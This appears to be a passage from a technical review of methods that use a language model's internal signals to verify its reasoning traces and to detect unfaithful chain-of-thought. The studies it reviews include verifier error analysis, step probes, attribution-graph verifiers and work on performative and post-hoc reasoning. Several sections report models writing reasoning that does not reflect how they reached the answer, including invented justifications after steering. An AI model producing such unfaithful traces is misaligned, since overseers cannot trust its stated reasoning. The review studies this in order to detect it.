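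Nearly all the effect of steering came from the early phases. On MATH-500 and the logic puzzles, steering only in the first phase produced the same results as steering throughout. Steering only in the last phase changed no answers on GSM8K or MATH-500. He and colleagues explain that late states are easier to classify because they are close to the outcome, while early changes have more of the trace left to influence. The steering test therefore supports the early directions, but the selection results depend on the last one.

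### How verifier errors compound

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much accuracy selection loses when a verifier makes mistakes. A model with 1 billion parameters, OLMo-2, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A program checked every answer against the label, and Hou then reversed a fixed share of the verdicts at random. In every row but the last two, the selector picked one of the 32 answers by its verdict:

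| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts | 0.772 |
| 10 percent of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| 30 percent reversed | 0.287 |
| 50 percent reversed | 0.211 |
| Check of the answer's format only | 0.213 |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 0.455 |
| One attempt | 0.209 |

A verifier with 10 percent of its verdicts reversed has an AUROC of 0.90, and one with 30 percent reversed has an AUROC of 0.70. Many signals in the literature have AUROCs in this range, usually measured across questions, which is the easier test. Selection with the 0.70 verifier was much worse than a majority vote.

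The errors matter so much because wrong answers often outnumber right ones. Suppose 2 of the 32 answers are correct. With 10 percent of verdicts reversed, the verifier accepts on average 1.8 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, so a random choice among them is right about 38 percent of the time. With 30 percent reversed, it accepts 1.4 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and the choice is right about 13 percent of the time. If half the answers are correct, the choice is still right about 90 percent of the time with 10 percent of verdicts reversed. The errors therefore do the most harm on hard questions, where a verifier would be most useful. A graded score with the same AUROC would usually do better than yes-or-no verdicts, because it leaves fewer answers tied at the top.

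The same errors did much less harm in training. When Hou used the verifier with 10 percent of its verdicts reversed as a reward, two training runs kept 91 and 106 percent of the improvement that exact rewards produced. Selection kept 57 percent. Correct answers still earn more reward on average, and training averages over thousands of answers, while selection depends on one. This may be why VIGOR's moderate ranking ability was enough for a useful reward. But Hou's errors were random and independent, whereas a real verifier may accept the same kind of wrong answer every time, and averaging wouldn't remove those errors.

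### Attention to the source text

In 2024, Chuang and colleagues used attention weights to steer a model's writing as it summarized or answered questions about a supplied text. Their detector, Lookback Lens, computes a lookback ratio for each head:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

where the two $\bar A$ are the average weights per token on the supplied text and on the words generated so far. If a head puts 60 percent of its attention on 300 context tokens and 40 percent on 20 generated ones, the averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.09. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 0.5, whatever the lengths. A logistic regression takes the ratios of all 1,024 heads in LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over a stretch of text, and estimates whether the stretch is supported by the source.

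The ratios cannot help choose the next token, because the model computes all the candidates from the same attention weights. Chuang and colleagues therefore sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one with the best score and repeated the process.

Probes on hidden states detected unsupported text better than Lookback Lens on the kind of task they were trained on, but they were less useful for choosing between generation paths. Their AUROCs on that kind of task were 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for Lookback Lens. On the other kind of task, the hidden-state probes fell to between 0.56 and 0.59 and Lookback Lens to 0.66. Chuang and colleagues then trained all the detectors on one set of news summaries and used them to guide the writing of another, XSum. The share of summaries that GPT-4o judged accurate rose from 49.0 to 58.6 percent with Lookback Lens. It stayed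 between 47.5 and 48.9 percent with hidden states, so sampling more text does not by itself explain the improvement. On questions about supplied passages, the gap was small, with accuracy rising from 71.2 percent to 74.2 percent with Lookback Lens and to between 73.0 and 73.9 percent with hidden states.

The ratios are still in use. *LEMON* (2026), on monitoring new models through their attention maps, computes them for every head and layer. *LookBack* (2026) applies a similar score to models that describe images and reduces the memory it needs. The score depends only on the total attention weight on the image's tokens, so the program can add up those weights at each step and store one number per generated token.

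### ReProbe and process reward models

ReProbe scores each step of a trace with a network of fewer than 10 million parameters. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version as "uncertainty heads". For each token, the network takes the attention weights on the few tokens just before it and the logits of the most likely candidates. A small transformer processes these features, averages them over the step and estimates the probability that the step is correct. The 2026 version can instead use hidden states from all layers.

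For training, Ni and colleagues had a model write three traces for each of 10,800 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself then labeled every step, with access to the correct answer. Ni and colleagues give the cost of labeling as $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

The table compares two uses of the scores on Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight test sets in mathematics, planning and general knowledge. The first column measures the detection of faulty steps by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is high if a score finds most faulty steps with few false alarms, and random guessing gives 0.28 here. The second column is accuracy when the score chooses among ten answers, or five for planning:

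| Score | Detecting faulty steps | Accuracy of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 0.28 | 59.8% |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.33 | 62.7% |
| Fewest steps | – | 61.9% |
| Best process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.57 | 61.5% |
| First version, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 62.8% |
| Hidden-state version, labels from the model itself | 0.60 | 62.3% |

ReProbe matches reward models about 800 times its size, but the probability of the whole text chose answers just as well, and picking the answer with the fewest steps did nearly as well. A perfect choice would have reached 75.8 percent, based on the average of the eight individual results, although the paper reports 72.1. Ni and colleagues (2026) left output confidence out of the main selection tests because it had detected faulty steps poorly, so those tests omitted the competitor that had tied with their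 method.

When Qwen3-1.7B ran in its native thinking mode, where it writes a long, free-form trace, one attempt averaged 52.8 percent over five test sets. Choosing among several attempts with either ReProbe or the probability of the whole text raised the average to 60.6 percent, and choosing with the best process reward model raised it to 63.0 percent.

Step-level search gave mixed results. The first version sampled five candidates for each step at a temperature of 1.5 and chose among them. Average accuracy was 49.9 percent with the uncertainty head and 48.8 percent with the best process reward model, both below the 59.8 percent for one ordinary attempt. The high temperature probably explains much of the loss, since it makes the model propose worse steps.

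In 2026, beam search with five traces and five candidates for each did better than choosing among finished answers, though it took far more computation. With beam search, the best version of ReProbe averaged 76.6 percent on seven of the test sets, compared with 71.6 and 70.7 percent for the two strongest process reward models. The same ReProbe averaged 69.9 percent when choosing among finished answers. Most of the gain from beam search came from university-level proofs, which rose from 74 to 96 percent, and calendar planning, which rose from 26 to 48 percent. Accuracy on MATH fell from 93 to 87 percent.

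The choice of features and labels changed ReProbe's average by up to 6.6 points, so its 5-point lead over the reward models is uncertain. The best version was trained on labels from DeepSeek-R1, which also graded the final answers on every test set except GSM8K, so the probe may have learned some of the grader's preferences.

ReProbe has a firmer advantage in speed, scoring 500 MATH solutions 2.6 to 25 times faster than process reward models did. MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an account from one of the universities involved, describes this as the speedup for beam search, but the measurement excluded the time the model spends generating text. ReProbe can also reduce the use of a larger verifier. Sending only doubtful steps to a process reward model avoided 56 percent of that model's evaluations on MATH without losing accuracy.

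### Two verifiers for finished traces

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning trace from Qwen3-8B into paragraphs and takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each one. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters reads these states in order and classifies each paragraph as right, wrong or neutral. The trace's score is the average probability of "right" across its paragraphs.

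The training labels cover only final answers, so every paragraph of a successful trace counts as right. The neutral class is for paragraphs that don't deserve their label. The loss for a paragraph is $-\log(p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{neutral}})$ in a successful trace and $-\log(p_{\text{wrong}} + p_{\text{neutral}})$ in a failed one. A verifier that called every paragraph neutral would have a loss of zero, so something other than this formula must prevent that.

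Yu and colleagues tested TrajSelector on 260 problems from six mathematics competitions, with 32 traces for each problem. Choosing a trace at random solved 104 problems, majority voting 124, the best of seven reward models 127, and TrajSelector 137. At least one trace was correct for 168 problems. TrajSelector's lead over voting was 13 problems, six of them from one competition, and the results apparently come from a single run.

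Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, use more of the model's internal state. During generation, the software stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. Zhuang and colleagues add a special token that attends to this key-value cache. A small set of extra weights is active only for that token, so the model's normal output doesn't change. A small network then converts the token's final hidden state into a score between 0 and 1. Each check takes a forward pass for one token and can be run at any point in the trace.

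They train the score to move steadily from 0.5 toward the outcome. At token $t$ of a trace with $T$ tokens, the target is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (y - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Halfway through a failed trace the target is 0.25, even if the model has made no mistake yet. Short correct traces also reach a high target sooner, so the score tends to favor them.

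Zhuang and colleagues took 128 traces per problem, discarded the half with the lowest scores, and weighted the votes of the rest. This beat plain majority voting by 2.3 to 7.9 points for three models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. A probe without the cache or the extra weights did worse.

They also tried choosing a single trace and stopping weak traces early. The table averages their results for two of the models. The token counts are calculated for traces of 6,000 tokens, which is the length they use as an example:

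| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.8% | 6,000 |
| Keep only the best trace after 600 tokens | 53.7% | 82,000 |
| Drop the worst trace every 10 tokens | 54.1% | 87,000 |
| Drop the worse half every 300 tokens | 54.5% | 80,000 |
| Finish all 128, return the highest score | 59.4% | 768,000 |
| Finish all 128, majority vote | 62.6% | 768,000 |
| Finish all 128, weighted vote | 68.3% | 768,000 |

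Returning the trace with the highest score was less accurate than a vote that ignored the scores, as Hou's experiment would suggest. The scores helped only when many traces contributed to the decision. Early stopping saved about 90 percent of the tokens, but 80,000 tokens would also be enough for 13 complete traces. Early stopping is worthwhile only if it beats a majority vote among those 13, and the published results don't include that comparison.

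### Output confidence and voting at equal cost

Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, in *Guided by Gut*, guide a step-level search with output confidence alone. A step of $m$ tokens receives the score

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p_l\Big) + 0.5\,N$$

where $p_l$ is the probability of token $l$ and $N$ is the share of the step's tokens that are new to the trace. The search runs 16 separate traces, chooses between two candidates for each step and ends with a vote weighted by confidence. It generates about as much text as 32 ordinary attempts but needs half the memory for the key-value cache.

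Without any additional training, this search did about as well as the same search with process reward models. With 32 candidates and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 65.0 percent of the AMC competition problems and 80.0 percent of MATH-500. The best reward model reached 63.3 and 82.0 percent, but took more than seven times as long and used over four times as much memory.

For the harder AIME problems, Ghasemabadi and colleagues first trained their models to be less confident when wrong. The reward was $1 + C^4$ for a correct answer and $1 - 10C^4$ for a wrong one, where $C$ is the model's confidence. On the 2024 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.9 percent with the search after this training, compared with 52.2 percent with majority voting. Without the training, the search scored 54.5 percent, so it added only 2.3 points over majority voting, less than the value of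 one of the 30 problems. On programming tasks, a two-candidate search scored 16.5 percent without the training and 20.1 percent with it, compared with 16.9 percent for one attempt.

The search became less accurate when the score chose among more candidates at each step. With 32 candidates in total, accuracy was 58.9 percent for two candidates per step, 47.0 percent for four and 44.0 percent for eight. Having more candidates per step makes it more likely that a wrong one has the highest confidence. It also leaves fewer traces for the final vote, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

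The following table compares majority voting with each method at the same number of attempts. The test sets differ between rows, so only the numbers within a row are comparable:

| Method | Signal | Attempts | Majority vote | Method | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReProbe, first version | Attention and logits | 10 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% |
| TrajSelector | Hidden states | 32 | 54.2% | 58.8% | 71.8% |
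| One-Token Verification | Key-value cache | 128 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 75.6% |
| DeepConf | Output confidence | 128 | 53.8% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Guided by Gut | Output confidence | 32 | 52.5% | 55.2% | – |

DeepConf, which weights votes by token probabilities, is the most useful comparison because Zhuang and colleagues tested it on the same traces as their own verifier. Without any training, it achieved about a third of the verifier's improvement over majority voting. The remaining 3.3 points are the best estimate here of what a trained verifier gains from internal signals. The verifier's weighted vote still scored almost 17 points below a perfect choice among the same 128 traces.

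## Whether the signals reveal the reasoning or only the result

A verifier can pick the better of several answers without measuring how the model produced any of them. The statement that a signal "assesses reasoning" can involve four separate claims, and each can be true when the next is false. For trace A in the soda problem, they are:

- The answer, 14, is right.
- The written steps are valid, so 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 and 36 − 22 = 14 both follow from the problem.
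- The model computed what it wrote. It got 22 by adding the three groups, and did not arrive at 14 first and then write steps that lead there.
- The signal measures that computation. Its value would differ if the model had reached 14 in another way, even with the same length and token probabilities.

Nearly all the AUROCs reported so far measure how well a signal predicts whether an answer is correct, and ReProbe's step labels mark whether a step is valid. Neither the answer labels nor the step labels describe what the model computed.

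### Right answers with invalid steps

Reasoning steps written in ordinary language are hard to check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that records which quantities each solution needs. In one problem, every manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, each with 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

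A program checks that each name in a trace is defined earlier, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the requested quantity. If a step used the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, the trace would fail, even though both numbers are 21 and the answer would still be 14.

The experimenters trained a small model with 124 million parameters on valid traces only, for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level:

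| Operations | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, so only comparing them with the problem could reveal the mistake.

Some of the 750 invalid traces that ended in the right answer probably did so by luck. If every wrong answer at this level also had an invalid trace, there were 2,470 invalid traces in total, and 30 percent of them ended in the right answer. Always answering zero would be right about 15 percent of the time. Guessing on a four-option test is right 25 percent of the time, so flawed traces could be labeled "correct" even more easily there.

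Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems solved 82 percent of problems within the training range, although every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. These traces were not helping, since a model trained to answer without any trace solved 88 percent. Traces did help when the experimenters scrambled only the first 30 percent of each trace's sentences. The model trained on these solved 75 percent of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25 percent for the model without traces. None of its traces were valid, but the check is strict because one scrambled block fails the whole trace even if the remaining sentences are right.

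Every training question was about the last quantity in the chain. In another test, the experimenters asked about a different quantity in the same text. Among correct solutions to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent. Nearly all the extra steps led toward the answer to the original question. The short, selective traces that the model usually writes may therefore come partly from a tendency to compute toward the end of the chain.

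Puduppully and colleagues point out that none of this shows what the model computed internally. A model could do the right calculation and describe it badly.

### Answers that the text has not reached yet

The steps can also be valid but unnecessary for the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the academic test MMLU that mostly requires recall, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Both are multiple choice. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's eventual choice in three ways:

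- An attention probe takes a learned weighted average of one layer's hidden states over the trace so far, and predicts the choice from it.
- Forced answering cuts the trace short and prompts the model to choose immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace so far and either names the choice or returns "N/A" if the text does not settle it.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved at more similar rates. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means that additional text helped both about equally:

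| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Forcing the model to answer, instead of using the probe, gave the same ordering. The researchers call the pattern on easy questions performative reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the final choice was above 90 percent from the first step, but the model went through all four options three times in its trace. On a question about Python, by contrast, until step 38 the probe predicted an answer that is right for Python 2. At that step the model noted a difference in Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

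How easy a question is depends on the model. Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to write more of their reasoning traces before a probe could predict their answers to the same MMLU questions.

Moments of backtracking, sudden realization or reconsideration were about half as frequent per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90 percent throughout, so they seem related to real uncertainty. But they tended to come after a change in the probe's prediction in some settings and before it in others, and the results depended on the size of the time window.

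The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. If a trace checks every option before naming one, the monitor has nothing to report until the end, even if the checking is genuine. Stopping early is a better test of whether the rest of the trace mattered. When DeepSeek-R1 was stopped once the probe reached 95 percent confidence and the probe's prediction was used as the answer, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 97 percent of its normal level, with 68 percent fewer tokens. The remaining text evidently did not change the result on most questions.

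### What an answer probe detects

A probe might also recover an answer because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined hidden states just before a trace named a wrong candidate answer. On artificial puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the next candidate in the text was 96.6 percent accurate. A probe trained to predict the final answer from the same hidden states was 22.1 percent accurate, close to the 18.6 percent expected from guessing.

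An exploratory experiment replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the hidden state from before another's. This changed the next name to the other candidate's in 70 percent of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5 percent. The hidden state at that point evidently affected the next few words much more than the final answer.

This doesn't explain away the results on easy questions. When Han and colleagues used the same type of attention probe on MMLU with Qwen3-8B, it beat a constant guess by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by 23 points for the next option in the text. The probe still beat a constant guess at the final answer by 40 points before the trace had mentioned any option letter. The puzzle and MMLU experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some probes did not train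 properly.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe may predict an answer that the model's own output doesn't yet favor, because a model can have information about an answer without preferring it. In the paper's experiments, the answer the model gave when prompted directly usually became stably correct only near the end of the trace. Forced answering partly avoids this problem because it uses the model's own output.

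Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether an early answer influences what follows. They asked five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. For each task, they took the average hidden state just before the trace began for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". On three tasks, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases. On logical deduction, AUROCs were only 0.69 to 0.88, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing the trace.

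They then added this direction to the hidden states during generation, and it flipped more answers than random perpendicular directions of the same length. This comparison is essential because the random directions also flipped up to about half the answers, as guessing on a two-way question would. In one flipped trace, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the new answer. The trace could also override the early answer. On a task about anachronisms, replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half the answers in every model.

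### Tracing the computation behind a step

These probes detect which answer a model is heading for, not how it gets there. The most ambitious attempt to measure the route is Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV, which Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) present in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four steps:

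1. They replace the feed-forward block in every layer, also called the MLP, with a transcoder. This is a network trained to produce nearly the same output as the block from the same input, but through a large set of features of which few are active at once. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and allows at most 128 of them to be active for any token. Some features have a recognizable meaning, such as multiplication.
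2. They build an attribution graph at the last token of each written step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next token, and its edges measure how much one node contributes to another.
3. They keep the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80 percent, and summarize them in a fixed list of numbers. The list includes the number of active features, their strength and distribution across layers, how densely the nodes are connected, and the shortest path from the input to the output. It also includes the probability of the top token and the entropy.
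4. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses this list to predict whether the step is correct.

An edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on the node per unit of activity. A feature with activity 2 and an effect of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

The classifier needs a label for every step. For generated arithmetic and Boolean expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept only labels on which a program and a larger Llama model agreed. For GSM8K they relied on the larger model, with some manual review. They discarded everything after the first error in a trace, because a correct calculation with a wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. These are the AUROCs:

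| Test set | Incorrect steps | Best competitor | CRV | CRV trained on another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.616 (arithmetic), 0.458 (GSM8K) |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 (Boolean), 0.551 (GSM8K) |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.570 (arithmetic), 0.444 (Boolean) |

CRV is clearly the best method on all three sets when its training data matches the test. The strongest competitor on arithmetic and GSM8K was energy, a score computed from the logits. Even CRV's score of 0.925 leaves many false alarms because errors are rare. A threshold that catches 95 percent of the arithmetic errors also flags 37 percent of the correct steps, so in 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues think the method takes too much computation for practical verification and present it as a scientific instrument,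 so the question is what it measures.

### How much of the score reflects the computation

An attribution graph describes a substitute model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation of a substitute applies to the original model only if both work in the same way, and that matching outputs are limited evidence of this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same graph-building software, explains that the software adds an error term for whatever part of the original block's output the transcoder misses, so the substitute matches the original on the one text being analyzed. The software also holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph cannot show why a head attended to the wrong number, although the mistake may have begun there.

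CRV uses the influence of the error terms as one of its inputs. If the transcoders reproduce unusual steps badly, the classifier could flag a step for being unusual without detecting anything about its logic.

Output confidence is also one of the inputs, but it doesn't explain most of the arithmetic result. Removing the group of inputs that includes probability and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.896, while removing the features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.883. Removing the measures of the graph's shape lowered it the least, to 0.909, although Zhao and colleagues describe the signal as a "structural fingerprint" of the computation.

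For a comparison in their appendix, they also built each graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. This lowered the AUROC to 0.860 on arithmetic. On GSM8K, the classifier did about as well without any record of the model carrying out the step (0.703) as it did with the finished step (0.702). It may have detected a poor plan, but it could also have detected a difficult problem or a point in the solution where errors are common.

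A method could take another shortcut on GSM8K, because the instructions for the labeling model count opening phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct steps. A method that only distinguished these phrases from calculations would still rank some correct steps above incorrect ones. For arithmetic, the researchers did check one kind of difficulty, the number of operators. CRV kept its lead when they considered problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately.

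The hidden-state probes compared with CRV were surprisingly weak, with AUROCs of about 0.54 on arithmetic and 0.56 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, they worked best on the embedding layer, which contains no information from other tokens. Hidden-state probes have done far better in other studies, though mostly on finished answers. CRV's lead may therefore be partly because these probes were poorly trained, on very few errors.

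CRV has not found a general sign of faulty reasoning, since its classifiers transfer poorly between test sets. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning fails in different ways on different tasks. That is plausible, and a classifier trained on all three sets did as well on GSM8K (0.706) as the specialized one. But the results would be the same if the classifiers had learned the surface regularities of each dataset.

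### Two corrected errors

The best argument that CRV's graphs capture something real is that they led the researchers to a component they could change to fix a mistake. The model had to evaluate $7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$. It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early (7 × 14 = 98) and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the graph for that step contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and generated the step again, the model added 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

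In a second case, the model evaluated $-(5 + (4 \times 9))$ as −42 instead of −41. Amplifying a multiplication feature corrected the error.

The researchers chose these single cases after the fact. They don't report how many other features they tried, how often the same change would spoil a correct solution, or what happens when they suppress an equally active but unrelated feature. The multiplication feature in the first example is in the last layer, after all attention between positions, so it can affect only the probabilities for the next token. Suppressing it may have done little more than make the word "Multiply" less likely than "Add", and banning "Multiply" might have worked just as well. Once the model had written "Add", the rest of the correct solution followed easily.

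An intervention is more convincing if its effect appears in the original model, because a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that do not occur there. Zhao and colleagues say they analyzed the modified model, so these two examples don't clearly provide that check.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to single lines of code written by the small model Gemma-2-2B. It reports that the graphs predicted whether a line was correct better than output confidence or layer-to-layer scores did, and that interventions could repair some errors. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the classifier learned to predict which lines GPT-4o would label wrong. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a similar classifier to answers based on retrieved documents, after finding that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs.

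### Comparing the circuit with the written trace

CRV predicts whether a step is correct. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used attribution graphs to test whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works sentence by sentence:

1. It selects a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the sentence or what followed.
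2. It builds an attribution graph for those tokens only, and a small network compresses the graph into one vector. This is the internal version of the sentence.
3. It averages the model's hidden states over the whole sentence at layer 15, and another small network converts the result to a vector of the same size. This is the external version.
4. It links each set of vectors into a graph of the whole trace and measures the distance between the two graphs. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

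The measure is the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which looks for the best match between the sentences of the two graphs:

$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i - y_k \rVert^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

The vectors $x_i$ and $y_k$ are the external and internal versions of sentences, and $A_{ij}$ and $B_{kl}$ are the strengths of the links between sentences. $\pi_{ik}$ is how much of sentence $i$ is matched with sentence $k$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the links count compared with the vectors.

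CIE-Scorer was 69 to 78 percent accurate on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces that people labeled faithful or unfaithful. A language model that judged the text was 53 to 74 percent accurate. CRV reached 68 percent on TruthfulQA and 63 percent on algebra problems, and ran out of memory on the other two parts. CIE-Scorer needed about half as much memory as CRV. CIE-Scorer transferred fairly well between some subjects but poorly to and from algebra.

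The distance looks like a direct measurement of the mismatch between text and computation, but it isn't one. The external version comes from hidden states, so both sides of the comparison are internal signals. More importantly, Shen and colleagues train the networks that produce the vectors with the loss

$$(1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\; m - s)$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unfaithful trace and $m$ is a chosen minimum distance. Training makes the distance small for traces labeled faithful and large for the others, whatever distinguishes them. If unfaithful traces tended to be longer, the networks could learn to make the distance grow with length.

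The labels are also a problem because the people who assigned them could not observe the computation. They read the traces and looked for signs such as a conclusion that the steps do not support. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited the benchmark and found that 69 percent of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer. Knowing only whether the answer was wrong would detect unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.70. None of the automatic metrics they tested exceeded that, and only a language model that read the trace did better, with 0.78.

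Among wrong answers alone, none of the metrics was detectably better than guessing, and the language model's AUROC fell to 0.68. Among correct answers, the better metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67 and the language model 0.83. The number of steps alone had an AUROC of 0.58 over all answers. CIE-Scorer's main results combine right and wrong answers, so its accuracy could come partly from detecting wrong answers.

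The audit also found a weakness in a common test of faithfulness, which removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. The test treats a larger change as evidence that the model relied on the steps. Traces that people had labeled faithful usually scored lower on this test than the others (AUROC 0.35), probably because a model that can really solve a problem can recover the missing step.

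Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, control for part of this. Their detector, VERITAS, uses a Jacobian lens, which is based on the average derivative of the last layer's hidden states with respect to an earlier layer's. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix, and then by the model's output matrix, gives the words that the state makes the model more likely to write. To find the words that distinguish faithful traces, they subtract the hidden states of an unfaithful trace from those of a faithful one for the same question, so the question's subject and difficulty largely cancel, as in PAIR. The two traces can still differ in whether their answers are right.

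VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful traces) of 0.75 with Qwen3 and 0.74 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for the best competitor for each model. Its advantage over a simple probe was sometimes small. On BonaFide, a separate benchmark, VERITAS reached 0.85 with Qwen3, and a probe on the last token's hidden state reached 0.82.

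### Evidence that a signal assesses reasoning

A signal that measures reasoning should add information to a classifier that already has the output confidence, the length of the trace, the position of the step and a measure of difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same question removes most of the differences in difficulty. Faithfulness needs to be tested separately for right and wrong answers, as the audit of FaithCoT-Bench shows. CRV reported results by number of operators and ran a test without confidence, but it did not apply all these controls at once.

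Step-level labels allow a stricter test. At 23 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' model produced 1,626 correct answers with valid traces and 384 with traces whose only errors were in how they used the problem. A signal tested on telling these two groups apart could not raise its AUROC by predicting whether the final answer is right, because every answer is right. A high AUROC would also be hard to achieve by detecting garbled text. None of the studies of internal signals discussed so far ran this test, although a program can generate as many such labels as needed.

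Even a perfect score on that test would only show that the signal detects valid steps. To link the signal to the computation, experimenters must intervene on the model and predict the effect in advance. In trace B of the soda problem, for example, they might identify a component that brings the stray 3 into the sum. They should then predict that disabling it changes the total from 25 to 22 and the answer from 11 to 14, and that disabling equally active components elsewhere does not. They would have to repeat this on many problems, in the original model, and count the failures. Cox and colleagues' steering experiment comes closest to this standard, because they predicted the direction of the change and included a control of the same size. Thought Anchors uses resampling as a comparable test of written sentences, but it doesn't test an internal component.

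Experimenters also have to show that their intervention can have an effect. Before interpreting a steering experiment, Han and colleagues checked whether steering at the point where the model writes its answer would change that answer. It changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment. Without this check, finding no effect at other points could have looked like evidence that the answer was already fixed.

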